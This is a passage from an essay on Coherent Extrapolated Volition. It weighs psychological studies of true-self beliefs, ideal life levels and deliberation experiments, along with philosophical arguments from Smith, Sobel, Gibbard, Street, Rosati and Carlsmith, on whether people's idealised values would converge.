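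Liberals and conservatives also disagreed more about the conservative changes, where they were 1.7 points apart, than about the liberal ones, where they were about half a point apart. One likely reason is that the liberal list included changes that many conservatives would welcome, such as becoming more generous or ceasing to vandalise abortion clinics, while few liberals would see a man ceasing to be gay, a change on the conservative list, as an improvement.

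*Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014) includes another result, from a case similar to Fred's. According to *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* (De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, 2018), participants read about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with men. Liberals were more likely to attribute the desire to his true self, while conservatives were more likely to attribute the belief to it. Lee and Feldman did not repeat this study.

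Under the wished-for-self clause, the AI is supposed to go by the man's own view of his desire, whatever liberals or conservatives think of it. But the people who design and check the AI will have to judge whether it has understood him. If they rely on their own sense of who he really is, they will probably conclude that his true self agrees with them.

De Freitas and colleagues tested how widespread the belief in a good true self is. They gave versions of the 2014 stories to 280 Americans and measured their misanthropy with questions such as whether people will take advantage of you if you aren't careful. The misanthropes expected a reformed character to go back to his bad ways. Yet even the most misanthropic participants thought changes for the better reflected the true self more than changes for the worse did, rating them 5.9 and 4.1 out of nine, respectively.

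They then compared 551 people from the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia who had passed an attention check. In all four countries, people thought good changes reflected the true self more than bad ones did, and the size of this difference did not vary significantly between countries. The American participants came from an online labour market and the others from universities, and 68 of the 170 Singaporeans failed the check, so the samples are weak evidence about whole nations. The researchers also chose changes that they expected everyone to judge alike, such as starting to treat ethnic minorities with respect, so people in the four countries may still disagree about what is good even if they agree that everyone is good deep down.

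Many people would also take guidance from this inner self. In *True-self-as-guide lay theory endorsement across five countries*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked 654 people in the United States, China, India, Singapore and South Korea whether the best way to make decisions is to follow who you really are, and found strong support. CEV may appeal to people for a similar reason. But a liberal and a conservative who both vote for an AI that will follow everyone's true self may each expect it to side with them.

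### How much of a good thing

People can also want different amounts of the same good. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked people how much health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem they would choose for themselves if they could have any level from 0 to 100. Excluding those who failed an attention check, they surveyed 2,392 people in nine places and then 5,650 in 27 countries.

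Most people wanted less than the maximum. Average ideals were mostly between 70 and 80, and in the first survey fewer than one person in ten chose complete happiness with no sadness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, where 100 is normal. With a hypothetical pill for eternal youth, only 29 per cent wanted to live forever, and half the participants would have chosen to live to 120 or less.

Hornsey and colleagues expected more modest ideals in what they called holistic cultures, those shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. In the larger survey, people in these countries averaged 72 on the five scales, compared with 78 elsewhere. This difference was reliable but small, with the type of culture accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation among individuals. With the pill, the median ideal lifespan was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere. The researchers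 classified countries by their traditions and did not measure how people thought, so something else about those countries may explain the differences.

These are mostly ideals for one's own life, so the differences need not cause much conflict. A man who would like to die at 100 has no reason to stop his neighbour from living to 500, unless they draw on the same pension fund. The survey also asked about ideals for society, on which the two groups of countries hardly differed. Of nine such ideals, which included morality, equality of opportunity and low crime, only freedom and creativity differed reliably in the larger survey.

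This result doesn't show that people would agree about the outcomes they have to share, because the survey could not have distinguished Nadia from Piotr. Australians, for example, had to say what "level of morality" they would choose for Australian society. Two people might both answer 90, one meaning that the country should ban abortion and the other that it should take in more refugees. Participants also answered each question separately, so nobody had to say how much freedom they would give up to reduce crime.

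### Whether people want what they lack

Participants in these studies gave their present opinions, usually on a rating scale, so none of the studies measures what people would wish after extrapolation. The participants hadn't learned anything new, lived with the changes they asked for, or heard other people's arguments the way participants in deliberation experiments do.

Gander and Wagner's results allow a rough guess about whether people would become more alike if they got the changes they now want. If those who have little of a trait want to gain a lot of it, and those who have plenty are content, granting everyone's wishes will tend to make them more alike. For most of the 24 strengths, people who had less of a strength tended to want more of it. The correlation between having a strength and wanting more of it averaged −0.26 among the German speakers and −0.14 among the English speakers,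 where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation and 0 no relation.

Correlations this weak may not be enough, because people who are equally honest today can want different amounts of change. Let *x* be a person's present level of a trait, *g* the change they want, and *r* the correlation between the two. If everyone got the change they wanted, the variance of the trait, which measures how much people differ, would be

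Var(*x* + *g*) = Var(*x*) + Var(*g*) + 2*r* · SD(*x*) · SD(*g*)

where SD, the standard deviation, is the square root of the variance. This is smaller than the present variance only if SD(*g*) is less than −2*r* times SD(*x*). With a correlation of −0.26, people's wishes for change would have to vary only about half as much as their present traits do, and with −0.14 little more than a quarter as much. Gander and Wagner measured traits and wishes on different scales, so their figures can't settle whether either condition holds. Some of the negative correlation may also arise because people who already rate themselves near the top see little room for more.

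The tendency to want what one lacks seems weaker for moral traits. Sun and Goodwin found that people's wishes for moral change were less closely related to their current traits than their other wishes for change were. Among Gander and Wagner's English speakers, the wish to be fairer or more forgiving was hardly stronger in people who had less of that quality.

In both samples, spirituality was the only strength that people wanted more of if they already had more of it. When *r* is positive, the formula implies that granting people's wishes always increases the differences among them. For example, a devout woman would become more devout, while her neighbour, who has no faith and doesn't want any, would stay the same.

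## Whether knowledge and reflection would bring ideals together

The devout woman and her neighbour disagree partly about a fact, whether there is a God who hears her prayers. If they both learned the answer, at least one of them would have to reconsider. The second step in the argument that idealising can widen disagreement is the claim that enough of the difference between people's ideals would remain after such discoveries. In the 1990s the philosopher Michael Smith argued instead that people who knew all the relevant facts and reasoned perfectly would probably want the same things.

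### Ideals that rest on beliefs

Some ideals depend on beliefs about the world. St Benedict's monk humbles himself before a God he believes in. A nationalist may admire the men who died for a valley because he thinks his people settled it first. If the monk lost his faith, or the nationalist saw good evidence that his people arrived last, each might give up his ideal.

An ideal might also survive the loss of the belief behind it. Fred still wishes to be free of hatred after he learns that celestial beings are a myth, and a former monk may find that he still can't stand boasting. A person often can't tell in advance whether his ideal would survive, because he has never had to do without the belief. An AI would have to work out what he would admire if he gave up that belief.

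Yudkowsky wrote without qualification that knowing more increases coherence. It does when people disagree because one of them is mistaken, but it can reduce coherence when people agree because they share a mistake. Suppose two women run a soup kitchen because they both mistakenly believe that God commands it. When they find out, one discovers that she cares about the hungry anyway, and the other leaves to paint, which she had always wanted to do. Their shared belief had hidden a difference between their ideals, and a religion with a billion members may hide many such differences. Nobody knows whether false beliefs now divide people more than they unite them, so nobody knows whether knowledge would bring people together on the whole.

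Some disagreements don't depend on any false belief. Nadia and Piotr both saw their friend give the wrong dose, and no further fact about the ward will settle whether honesty or loyalty comes first. Wolf and Ryan could read every document about St Francis and still disagree about whether to wish to be like him. Showing that such people would eventually agree requires an argument about reasoning as well as facts.

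### Smith's argument for agreement

Smith gave such an argument in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). Thirty years later, Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, restated it and took part of it back. The original argument has four steps:

1. A person has a reason to do something only if everyone who was fully rational would want it done in that person's circumstances.
2. Fully rational people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly. Correct deliberation includes imagining outcomes vividly and making one's desires general and coherent, but it does not require any particular desire.
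3. Moral argument tends to bring people into agreement, and the best explanation is that they are approaching moral truths that are hard to see but that reflection alone can reveal.
4. So fully rational people would probably converge in their desires, and some reasons apply to everyone.

The first step may look far too strong. Smith took it because the desires people happen to have seem arbitrary. If one man's coherent desires favour kindness and another's favour conquest, and there is nothing more to say, then morality is relative to the person. Smith wanted to avoid this without supposing that moral facts exist apart from anything in nature, so he required agreement among all possible rational beings, not just actual ones. If every actual person happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and a world of different creatures would have a different morality.

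Smith thinks rational people can have opposite tastes in drinks and still agree about what to do in each other's place, because he treats such preferences as part of a person's circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that a good wine bar would give him a reason to go there if he preferred wine.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, pointed out that Smith can treat a taste as one of a person's circumstances, but he can't treat an ideal that way. Someone with an ideal wants to live by it even in circumstances where he no longer cares about it. Sobel borrowed the distinction from Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, but he wants not to be cruel even if he someday wants to be. For their desires to converge, rational people would have to agree about which of their preferences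 are ideals and also have the same ideals.

Smith's theory requires fully rational people to agree about more than morality. Sobel mentions people who want to dress fashionably even if they stop wanting to look fashionable. They don't think that people who dress unfashionably are immoral or irrational. Gibbard called such ideals *existential*, meaning that they are choices about what kind of person to be that the chooser does not think reason dictates. If Smith is right, becoming fully rational must either remove every ideal of this kind or show its holder that reason dictated it all along. Strawson's ascetic and his lover of luxury would therefore have to agree about how to live if they became fully rational, even if neither had ever wronged anybody.

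### Which steps the critics deny

Sobel rejects the first step. On Smith's view, if rational people failed to converge, nobody would have any reason to do anything, not even to avoid pain. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously. He likes chocolate ice cream better than vanilla, and he thinks this gives him a reason to choose it whatever other rational beings want. Smith could reply that a particular reason requires agreement only about that reason, but Sobel would still say that liking chocolate better is enough to give him a reason to choose it.

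Sobel also thought the evidence in the third step was poor. Many of the moral arguments that produced agreement in the past contained bad logic and false claims, or were aimed at people in no position to object. Some succeeded because of who made them. Others persuaded people who already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary, and two people who both call an act "cruel" already agree about a great deal. Smith would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Sobel showed that Smith had given no good reason to think rational people would agree, but he didn't show that they would disagree.

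Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, was more pessimistic and gave several reasons to doubt that rational people would converge at all. He concluded that if there are reasons for action, we should doubt either Smith's account of what they are or his claim that they are the same for everyone.

Gibbard's best-known contribution to this debate is the ideally coherent Caligula, an imaginary Roman emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, and he enjoys causing pain because he can vividly imagine what his victims feel. His desires are general and fit together well, perhaps better than those of most decent people, who have to balance the needs of their children, their work and the poor. Unlike Hare's fanatic, he need not think that anyone ought to do anything. Caligula meets all the conditions in the second step and still does not want what other rational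 people want. So if he is possible, the conditions do not guarantee the agreement in the fourth step.

One way to exclude Caligula is to show that he contradicts himself. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity, because it is the source of those reasons. Caligula could still value his own humanity and nobody else's, and Korsgaard recognised that she needed a further argument to show that valuing his own commits him to valuing other people's. If that argument succeeds, Caligula contradicts himself when he disregards the humanity of his victims.

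Sharon Street, another philosopher, doubts that any such argument can succeed. Like Korsgaard, she is a constructivist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists hold that truths about reasons depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. But Street thinks that valuing things does not in itself commit anyone to valuing anything in particular, so what people have reason to do depends on the values they start with. She therefore rejects Smith's first step, as Sobel does, and agrees with Gibbard that coherence does not lead to the same desires from every starting point. On her view, a coherent Caligula has reason to torture people, and the rest of us have excellent reasons to lock him up.

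In 2009 Street defended a group of such "ideally coherent eccentrics". One of them, invented by Derek Parfit, cares about his future like anyone else but is indifferent to what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday to avoid mild pain on Monday. Most people think he must be irrational. Street replied by asking what exactly we are imagining. Suppose he minds the agony once Tuesday arrives. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that his earlier selves are then in conflict with his Tuesday self, because they plan to make it suffer. If he doesn't mind the agony even on Tuesday, it is harder to find his mistake, and he seems more like a different kind of creature than a confused human being.

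Smith's claim was about all possible rational beings, so a single possible eccentric like Caligula refutes it. CEV needs strong agreement only among the people who actually exist, and it could still work if several of them were like Caligula. If Gibbard and Street are right, though, any such agreement would come from what humans happen to have in common, not from reason alone.

### Smith's second attempt

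Smith now accepts that the argument in his book fails. To explain why, he invents two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon. Each adjusts general principles and particular judgements until they fit, and each carefully considers the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks that morality consists of principles people could justify to one another.

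If ideal reasoners would agree, then when two people disagree, at least one of them has gone wrong. Smith can't say that the mistaken person began from false moral premises, because he wanted to use the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish what the moral truths are. In his book he had blamed lasting disagreement on group-think and intellectual arrogance, but he later admitted that he could not say what counts as either without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. His answer also has trouble with Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason to give up crime. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's reply to this example is inadequate, and that his condition for moral rightness is stronger than it looks because it requires people's desires to converge fully.

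Smith's new argument starts from what an agent is. We can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts without approving of parasites, and Smith thinks we can likewise rank agents by how reliably they find out how the world works and do what they have reason to do. An agent is less reliable if his present self may sabotage his later self or his neighbours may interfere with him. Smith concludes that ideal agents would share two desires. They would want everyone to have the ability to learn how to get what they want and to get it. They would also want not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability, except when someone uses it to interfere with others.

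Smith describes this as a more limited convergence than the one he claimed in 1994. All possible ideal agents have the two desires because having them is part of what makes an agent ideal, which makes the argument weak as a prediction about real people. A coherent Caligula might accept that he is not an ideal agent in this sense and not care, just as he might accept that he is a bad tennis player. CEV would move him towards his own ideal, which is not Smith's.

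For people who do care about being good agents, the two desires could prevent some disputes. Starving people can't pursue much of anything, so a wish that everyone be able to pursue their aims would probably push Boris to spend more than 10 per cent on relieving need. But once everybody was fed and free, Boris could still want cathedrals and Ana more nurses. Smith says that a person's other reasons depend on what they happen to want, so the two desires would leave most of Strawson's ideals unchanged.

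### Gandhi and King

Yudkowsky expected any agreement to come from corrections to people's beliefs, reasoning and impulses, and from what he saw as the tendency of hatreds to cancel out while the goodwill of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up. He allowed that some moral reasoning might be so evident that anyone with an open mind would have to accept it, but he did not think this would happen.

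The example uses Gandhi and King because they loved everyone. Two people with that ideal will agree on a good deal, but their agreement is not evidence about people whose ideal is to be feared by their rivals, to be remembered as great, or to be left alone with their books. Extending the example to humanity requires assuming that most people's ideals already include love of everyone or would come to include it, which is part of what the example was supposed to support.

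Yudkowsky wrote that ordinary people's views don't often get into the history books, so the famous cases of kindness may give a false picture. He considered what might happen if only 20 per cent of people are nice or would become so when extrapolated. The other 80 per cent might vote for a rule that anyone with enough computing power may do anything with it, including create innocent minds and torture them. They might even vote to leave the nice people out of later decisions. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but refused to rig the procedure against it. He thought anyone who adjusted CEV until it gave the right answer might as well abandon it.

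The claim that hatreds cancel out also depends on the example. The hatreds of Israelis and Palestinians can cancel because each group hates the other. Suppose instead that nine tenths of a country despise a small sect whose members want only to be left in peace. No opposite hatred cancels the majority's, so it adds up as love does. The sect's strong objection would count against the majority in CEV, but it would have to outweigh a wish that nine people in ten share.

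Loving everyone doesn't guarantee the same wishes either. In 1932 the British government in India announced separate electorates for the people whom Hindu society treated as untouchable, as their best-known leader, B. R. Ambedkar, had asked. Gandhi also wanted to end untouchability, but he thought separate electorates would divide Hindus permanently, and he began a fast to the death in prison. Ambedkar gave way and accepted reserved seats instead. Gandhi loved these people, but he still opposed what their leader thought they needed.

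### Whether the past would have agreed with the present

A more hopeful argument comes from history. Extrapolating the wishes of Americans in 1800 might not have made slavery permanent, because its defenders relied on claims about the abilities of black people, the will of God and the contentment of slaves. Anyone who had learned that these claims were false, and had vividly imagined a slave's life, would have found slavery much harder to defend. The values of 1800 might not have survived their holders' own reflection. If so, the difference between those values and today's exaggerates how far apart people's considered ideals are.

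Yudkowsky used the same period to argue that past generations should not have a veto over the future. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that slavery had ended, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He expected something in our own future to horrify us in the same way, however well things go.

The argument works best for people who defended slavery because of mistaken beliefs. A planter who admired the leisured life of a gentleman, and knew how the people in his fields suffered for it, might have kept that ideal even with better information. We can't know from history how many planters were like him, because nobody gave them that information to see whether their ideals changed.

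Moral change in the past also had causes other than reflection. In a Forethought essay on whether future people will agree, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that many countries gave up the slave trade under pressure from Britain. The Mormon Church once treated polygamy as a religious duty. In 1890, after years of pressure from the federal government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy, and many are surely sincere, but this belief came after outside pressure had changed what Mormons did.

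Moorhouse and MacAskill offer three explanations for the spread of liberal values that would give no reason to expect further agreement. One is luck, since a different country might have industrialised first or won the Second World War. Another is that liberal societies do better economically under present conditions, which may not last. The third is that trade and the fear of war give countries reasons to conform. People also tend to see history as progress because they judge it by the values it has produced. To illustrate this, Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Douglas Hofstadter's description of people standing along a beach at sunset. Each sees a line of light on the water that seems to lead straight to them, and could think they were lucky to be standing in the right place.

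Values may not even be converging now. The same essay cites a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who found that over the last 40 years Western countries had moved away from the rest of the world on matters such as divorce, euthanasia and homosexuality.

None of this is strong evidence against CEV, because an AI that extrapolated people's wishes could leave out the influence of armies and trade sanctions. But by the same reasoning, agreement that people reached under pressure does not show that they would have agreed without it.

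### What happens when people deliberate

Experiments can remove some of the pressure. In September 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. The group resembled the electorate. They read balanced briefing papers, talked in small groups with a moderator, and questioned experts about immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Both the participants and more than 800 other voters who stayed at home answered the same questions before and after the weekend, so the researchers could separate its effect from that of the news.

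Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the proposals that had divided them most. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from about 80 per cent to about 40. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from about 60 per cent to about 20. Members of each party also felt more warmly towards the other.

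These are large changes, but they concern policies. A voter may drop the savings bonds because she has learned what they cost or now doubts they would work, and still want the same kind of society she wanted before the weekend. A Republican who no longer wants to send people home first may admire respect for the law just as much but have decided that the policy is impractical. Nobody asked the participants what kind of person they wished to be. The results support Yudkowsky's claim that some disagreements come from missing information and unfamiliarity, but they can't show how much disagreement would remain if both were removed.

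Discussion among like-minded people can move groups further apart. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about sixty people from two Colorado cities discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups from Boulder were mostly liberal and those from Colorado Springs mostly conservative. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and members of each group differed less from one another. Psychologists call this *group polarisation*.

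The two experiments differed in more than the mix of people, since the voters in Texas also had moderators and balanced papers. Still, they suggest that having "grown up farther together" could make people's wishes more alike or less alike, depending on who grows up with whom. If an AI extrapolated each village or congregation mostly separately, it might find agreement within each group but deeper division between groups. Mixing everyone from the start might produce broader agreement, but many people would never choose to grow up that way. Someone who wants to raise children among fellow believers may regard the mixing as an attack on her ideal.

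### What reflection leaves open

Some readers of early drafts told Moorhouse and MacAskill that under the right conditions almost anyone, even a dictator, would discover what is truly good and be moved to pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree. The agreement they have in mind must be widespread, accurate and strong enough to motivate people, and they think it is unlikely even with help from AI systems that reason about ethics better than any human.

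Their picture of reflection as a random walk can be made more exact. If two people start from the same view and wander independently, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of time. But suppose that something also draws them towards the same place. Let each person's view change at every step by a random amount with variance *σ*², and let each also move a fraction *k* of the way towards a common point. After many steps, the variance of the difference between them settles at

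2*σ*² / (1 − (1 − *k*)²)

With *σ* equal to 1 and *k* equal to 0.1, the typical difference stays at about 3.2 however long they reflect. Without any pull, it is about 14 after a hundred steps and 141 after ten thousand. So even a weak pull keeps people fairly close if it draws them towards the same place. If Ana's ideal draws her to one point and Boris's draws him to another, they end up about as far apart as those points are.

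People's ideals might converge if there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that such a truth would make convergence more likely, but they expect it to strike most people as strange, and people who came to believe it might not act on it. If believing it would force people to act on it, they might prefer not to learn what it is.

If there is no such truth, people's ideals could converge only through something people share, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are too weak for that. They imagine two people who have both become classical utilitarians, which is far more agreement than we should expect. The two would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best (including ones no one has had yet), and how to reflect. One may give up a strong intuition for a simple theory while the other keeps the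 intuition and accepts a messier theory, and factual knowledge does not settle which of them is reflecting correctly.

Many people might also decline to reflect that openly. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. Similarly, someone may want an AI to work out what his religion or environmentalism requires without questioning it. Yudkowsky's procedure extrapolates people as they wish to be extrapolated, so it would presumably have to respect such limits. Someone who forbids any examination of his ideal may therefore keep it even if it rests on a mistake.

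Some commenters on the essay replied that after reflection they would expect to want other people's wishes to be satisfied too, at least those of people fairly like themselves. This would bring people's wishes together without making their ideals the same, much as Smith's two desires would. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the point has some force but doubt that people can rely on it. They write that a person who expects to share other people's preferences after so much change may be like a six-year-old who is sure that he and a classmate will be best friends forever.

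Their pessimism depends partly on how much agreement they require. They argued in an earlier essay that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so in their view even a slight difference between two people's final views can mean that one of them loses nearly everything. An AI that gave only emergency aid could work with much less agreement, and human beings might well have enough in common for that, even if creatures with different psychologies would disagree. A contributor to the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes two groups who both want to prevent an obvious catastrophe from AI, though one wants the future to remain recognisably human in its values and the other hopes that very different beings with different values will replace us.

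## One person with several ideal selves

Ana has one ideal self, who would spend 90 per cent of her society's common resources on relieving need, but a real person may have several ideal selves. Strawson thought one person could feel drawn to opposed ideals, and even someone devoted to a single ideal might end up with different ideal selves depending on what they learned first. If Ana had several ideal selves, an AI would have to choose among them before it could compare her with Boris.

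Philosophers encountered this problem in theories of what is good for a person. Railton's theory gives Lonnie an answer only if his ideal advisor has one settled view. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel called the whole approach "unworkable", and Connie Rosati criticized it on related grounds the following year. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author later asked whether Sobel's objections also threaten CEV, and Yudkowsky answered in the comments on their post.

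### Too many voices

People judge lives differently at twenty and at sixty. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have children, and fully informed versions of her at both ages advise her. The younger advisor may tell her to keep her freedom and the older one to start a family. We could give one of them the final say, but it is hard to see why that age should count for more. We could balance their advice, but we would need to know how much weight each advisor deserves. We could also suppose that full information would make them agree, but that needs an argument, just as Smith needed one to show that different people would agree.

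One of the commenters replied that a theory should be no more precise than its subject. Just as no exact number of grains makes a heap, perhaps neither life is better for the woman if her advisors are divided. This is a good defence of a theory of what is good for people, but it is less useful to an AI, which has to act on something.

Yudkowsky replied that he had always meant CEV to consider a range of outcomes for each person. He thought the only limit on the number of voices was how many a computer can model. He suggested combining them using Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which versions of a person vote and bargain. A parliament would produce a decision, but somebody has to choose its members, and a different choice could change the result.

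### Living every life

Sobel also doubted that anyone could become fully informed about the lives open to them. He thought a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. A man who remembered years of applause as a singer would not experience a monastery the way a lifelong monk does.

In *Phenomenal Well-Being*, Campbell (2006) illustrates the difficulty with Kennedy's assassination. Someone who relived 1963 many times, remembering the earlier times, would feel the shock only once. The advisor therefore has to forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end.

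Sobel saw two problems with this amnesia. When the memories return, the person judging the lives has a point of view formed by all of them, which may be very different from that of anyone who lived just one. The monk's peace of mind may look like ignorance to someone who also remembers being a physicist. The process might also drive the advisor insane. We could require a sane advisor, but perhaps nobody enough like the actual person would stay sane.

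Campbell thinks the amnesia could work, because something like it happens when we wake from a dream. The dream seemed real while it lasted, and afterwards we remember both how it felt and the rest of our lives. He proposes that an idealised person compare possible lives two at a time by how satisfying they felt. A life gets two points for each win and one for each comparison she cannot decide. If she cannot decide between X and Y, or between Y and Z, but clearly finds X more satisfying than Z, then X scores three, Y two and Z one.

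This may be a fair way to measure satisfaction, but Campbell does not claim that it shows which life a person should want. The most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and Campbell hopes that most people's idealised selves would not want that life for them. Something else has to determine how much satisfaction matters compared with other things, and people's ideals differ on this.

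Yudkowsky doubted that the person living a life is the right judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he didn't want an AI to treat this as a reason to give it to him. He wanted the AI to work out how he would judge each possible life by his present values, including how much he now cares about satisfying the desires he would have in that life. An AI that did this would predict lives without living them, so it would have no experiences to forget.

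He admitted that this mostly moves Sobel's problem into the method of extrapolation rather than solving it. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) mentions someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, but would love it. Most of us think pineapple would be good for this person. Yet the desire for pineapple, like the desire for heroin, would appear only after the experience. An AI that ignored all such desires would protect people from addiction but might also keep them from discovering anything new to love. To tell the two cases apart, the AI has to judge which changes in a person are improvements.

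### Better off dead

In Sobel's last objection, the improved self sees the actual self much as we might see a version of ourselves with severe brain damage. It might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead, because it is used to far greater powers. Sobel worries that this verdict would come from the contrast between the two lives and would show little about how good the actual life is.

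Yudkowsky attributed the verdict to how people weigh losses and gains. They typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so their opinion of an outcome depends on where they start. Such opinions contradict one another, and he thought an AI would have to replace them with consistent ones before it could extrapolate anyone's preferences. The improved self would then judge the actual person's life without comparing that life to its own, and could see how much joy a modest improvement would bring. Another commenter added that a being so much better off would more naturally advise raising the actual person to its own level.

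These replies work when the verdict comes from a bias, but an ideal can lead to the same verdict without any bias. A man who admires warriors may believe that a life dependent on others is not worth living. If he is now old and frail, his ideal self might want him dead, and correcting for the pain of losses would not change its mind.

### An advisor with no character of her own

Sobel doubted that an advisor could judge every life fairly, while Rosati doubted that the advisor would still be anyone in particular. In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) explains her argument by comparing two kinds of choice. Someone who chooses peach ice cream over licorice has the same tastes afterwards. But someone who chooses between becoming a sympathetic person, alert to what others feel, and living in "resolute obtuseness" is also choosing which feelings to develop and which to stifle. Normally,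 a person can fully appreciate only the life that fits her own character. An advisor who could appreciate both lives would have to change her character to suit each, so she would have no character of her own from which to prefer either.

If Rosati is right, full information does not determine a single point of view. Norlin replied that she had shown only that a fully informed advisor is very hard to imagine. He also noted that her argument applies to advisors who know everything about a person's options, not to those who know only as much as that person is capable of knowing. This helps CEV, which asks only what people would want if they "knew more". But people could learn more in many ways, and learning different things may produce different advisors.

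Rosati also argued that a person's good must be connected with what she cares about, and she may not care what her advisor wants. Norlin's example is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how this hurts them, but the woman has none. She may not care what this empathetic advisor wants, just as someone who hates chocolate wouldn't care what an imaginary self who loves it wants.

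An advisor may also change in ways that the facts allow but do not require. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a fully informed self who undergoes such a religious conversion and then wants the actual person to convert too. Shemmer would allow only advice that the advisor could in principle justify to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. This rules out some unwelcome advice, but Shemmer thinks what remains no longer matches our ordinary idea of a person's well-being.

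In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu says Rosati complained that theories like Railton's identify a person with her present motives, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers by counting a person's ideals among her motives. If the blunt woman wishes she were kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to an advisor with more empathy. CEV's wished-for-self clause relies on ideals in much the same way. This works well for someone with a single clear ideal, but a woman who admires both gentleness and fearless honesty again has two advisors.

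### A novel that makes people selfish

Carlsmith examined these problems in a 2021 essay on the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of them would value, which had been roughly his own best guess. He begins with Clippy, an imaginary robot with the instruction "maximize paperclips!" written in a particular place in its software. We could make Clippy far cleverer and better informed, then check that the instruction was still there. Humans have no such place, only a tangle of desires, beliefs and habits that idealisation has to turn into a settled set of values. We cannot check whether idealisation has preserved a person's final values, because the person has none until it finishes.

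Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. Suppose Ruth, who thinks of herself as an altruist, learns that the novel would convert her too. Before reading it, she considers it a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards she would say it had shown her a better way to live. To determine what her ideal self would value, we have to decide whether that self has read the novel.

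Full information seems to require that Ruth read the novel. Sobel's 2009 article argues that the point of informing people is to show them what their options would be like, and the novel may show her very accurately what it is like to live for oneself. But reading it also changes what she wants, and knowing what a life is like does not tell her whether she ought to want that life.

We might disqualify influences that would work whatever their message, such as an orator who can convince people of anything. The novel may work only because of its message about selfishness, in which case it would pass. But Carlsmith points out that this test is unreliable. People who are attached to their home town would have become attached to another if they had grown up there, but few of us think this makes the attachment illegitimate.

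The order of Ruth's reading may matter as well. Suppose she gives away 50 per cent of her spare income. The novel halves whatever its readers give, and a nurse's memoir raises it by 20 percentage points. If Ruth reads the novel first, she falls to 25 per cent and then rises to 45. If she reads the memoir first, she rises to 70 and then falls to 35. Rereading the books would not settle her giving at one level, because if she kept alternating between them, she would end up swinging between 20 per cent after the novel and 40 after the memoir. Her ideal self's generosity would then depend on when the AI told her to stop reading.

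Asking Ruth how she would like to be idealised may not settle the question, because she might want to leave the novel out but also admire people who are not afraid of books. Carlsmith compares someone with such a conflict to a group that cannot agree on how to vote. Telling the group to vote in the best way would not help. Even a clear preference could be mistaken. Some people would choose to fix their beliefs early and never learn anything that might disturb them, and most of us would hesitate to call the result their ideal selves.

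The AI could instead ask an idealised Ruth which procedure is best, but she will approve of the one that produced her, whether she read the novel or avoided it. Almost any procedure can pass this test, including one that turns her into a maker of paperclips. We could have ten copies of Ruth think about each step for a thousand years, but we would have no clear reason to choose those numbers over a hundred copies or a billion years. Each added check is another procedure that could go wrong, so there is no obvious place to stop.

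### Choosing whom to become

Carlsmith concluded that people have to decide, at least in part, whom to become, and cannot simply discover their ideal self and obey it. The decision creates an answer that did not exist before. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self even if every reasonable procedure led to it, because what we would become under certain conditions is one more fact for us to respond to.

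Defenders of idealisation can reply that Ruth's possible ideal selves may disagree about how much to give away, but hardly any of them would devote her life to eating bricks or torturing cats. Carlsmith accepts that such agreement may be enough to show that some choices would be mistakes for her. Defenders can also point out that many useful concepts, such as baldness, have vague boundaries.

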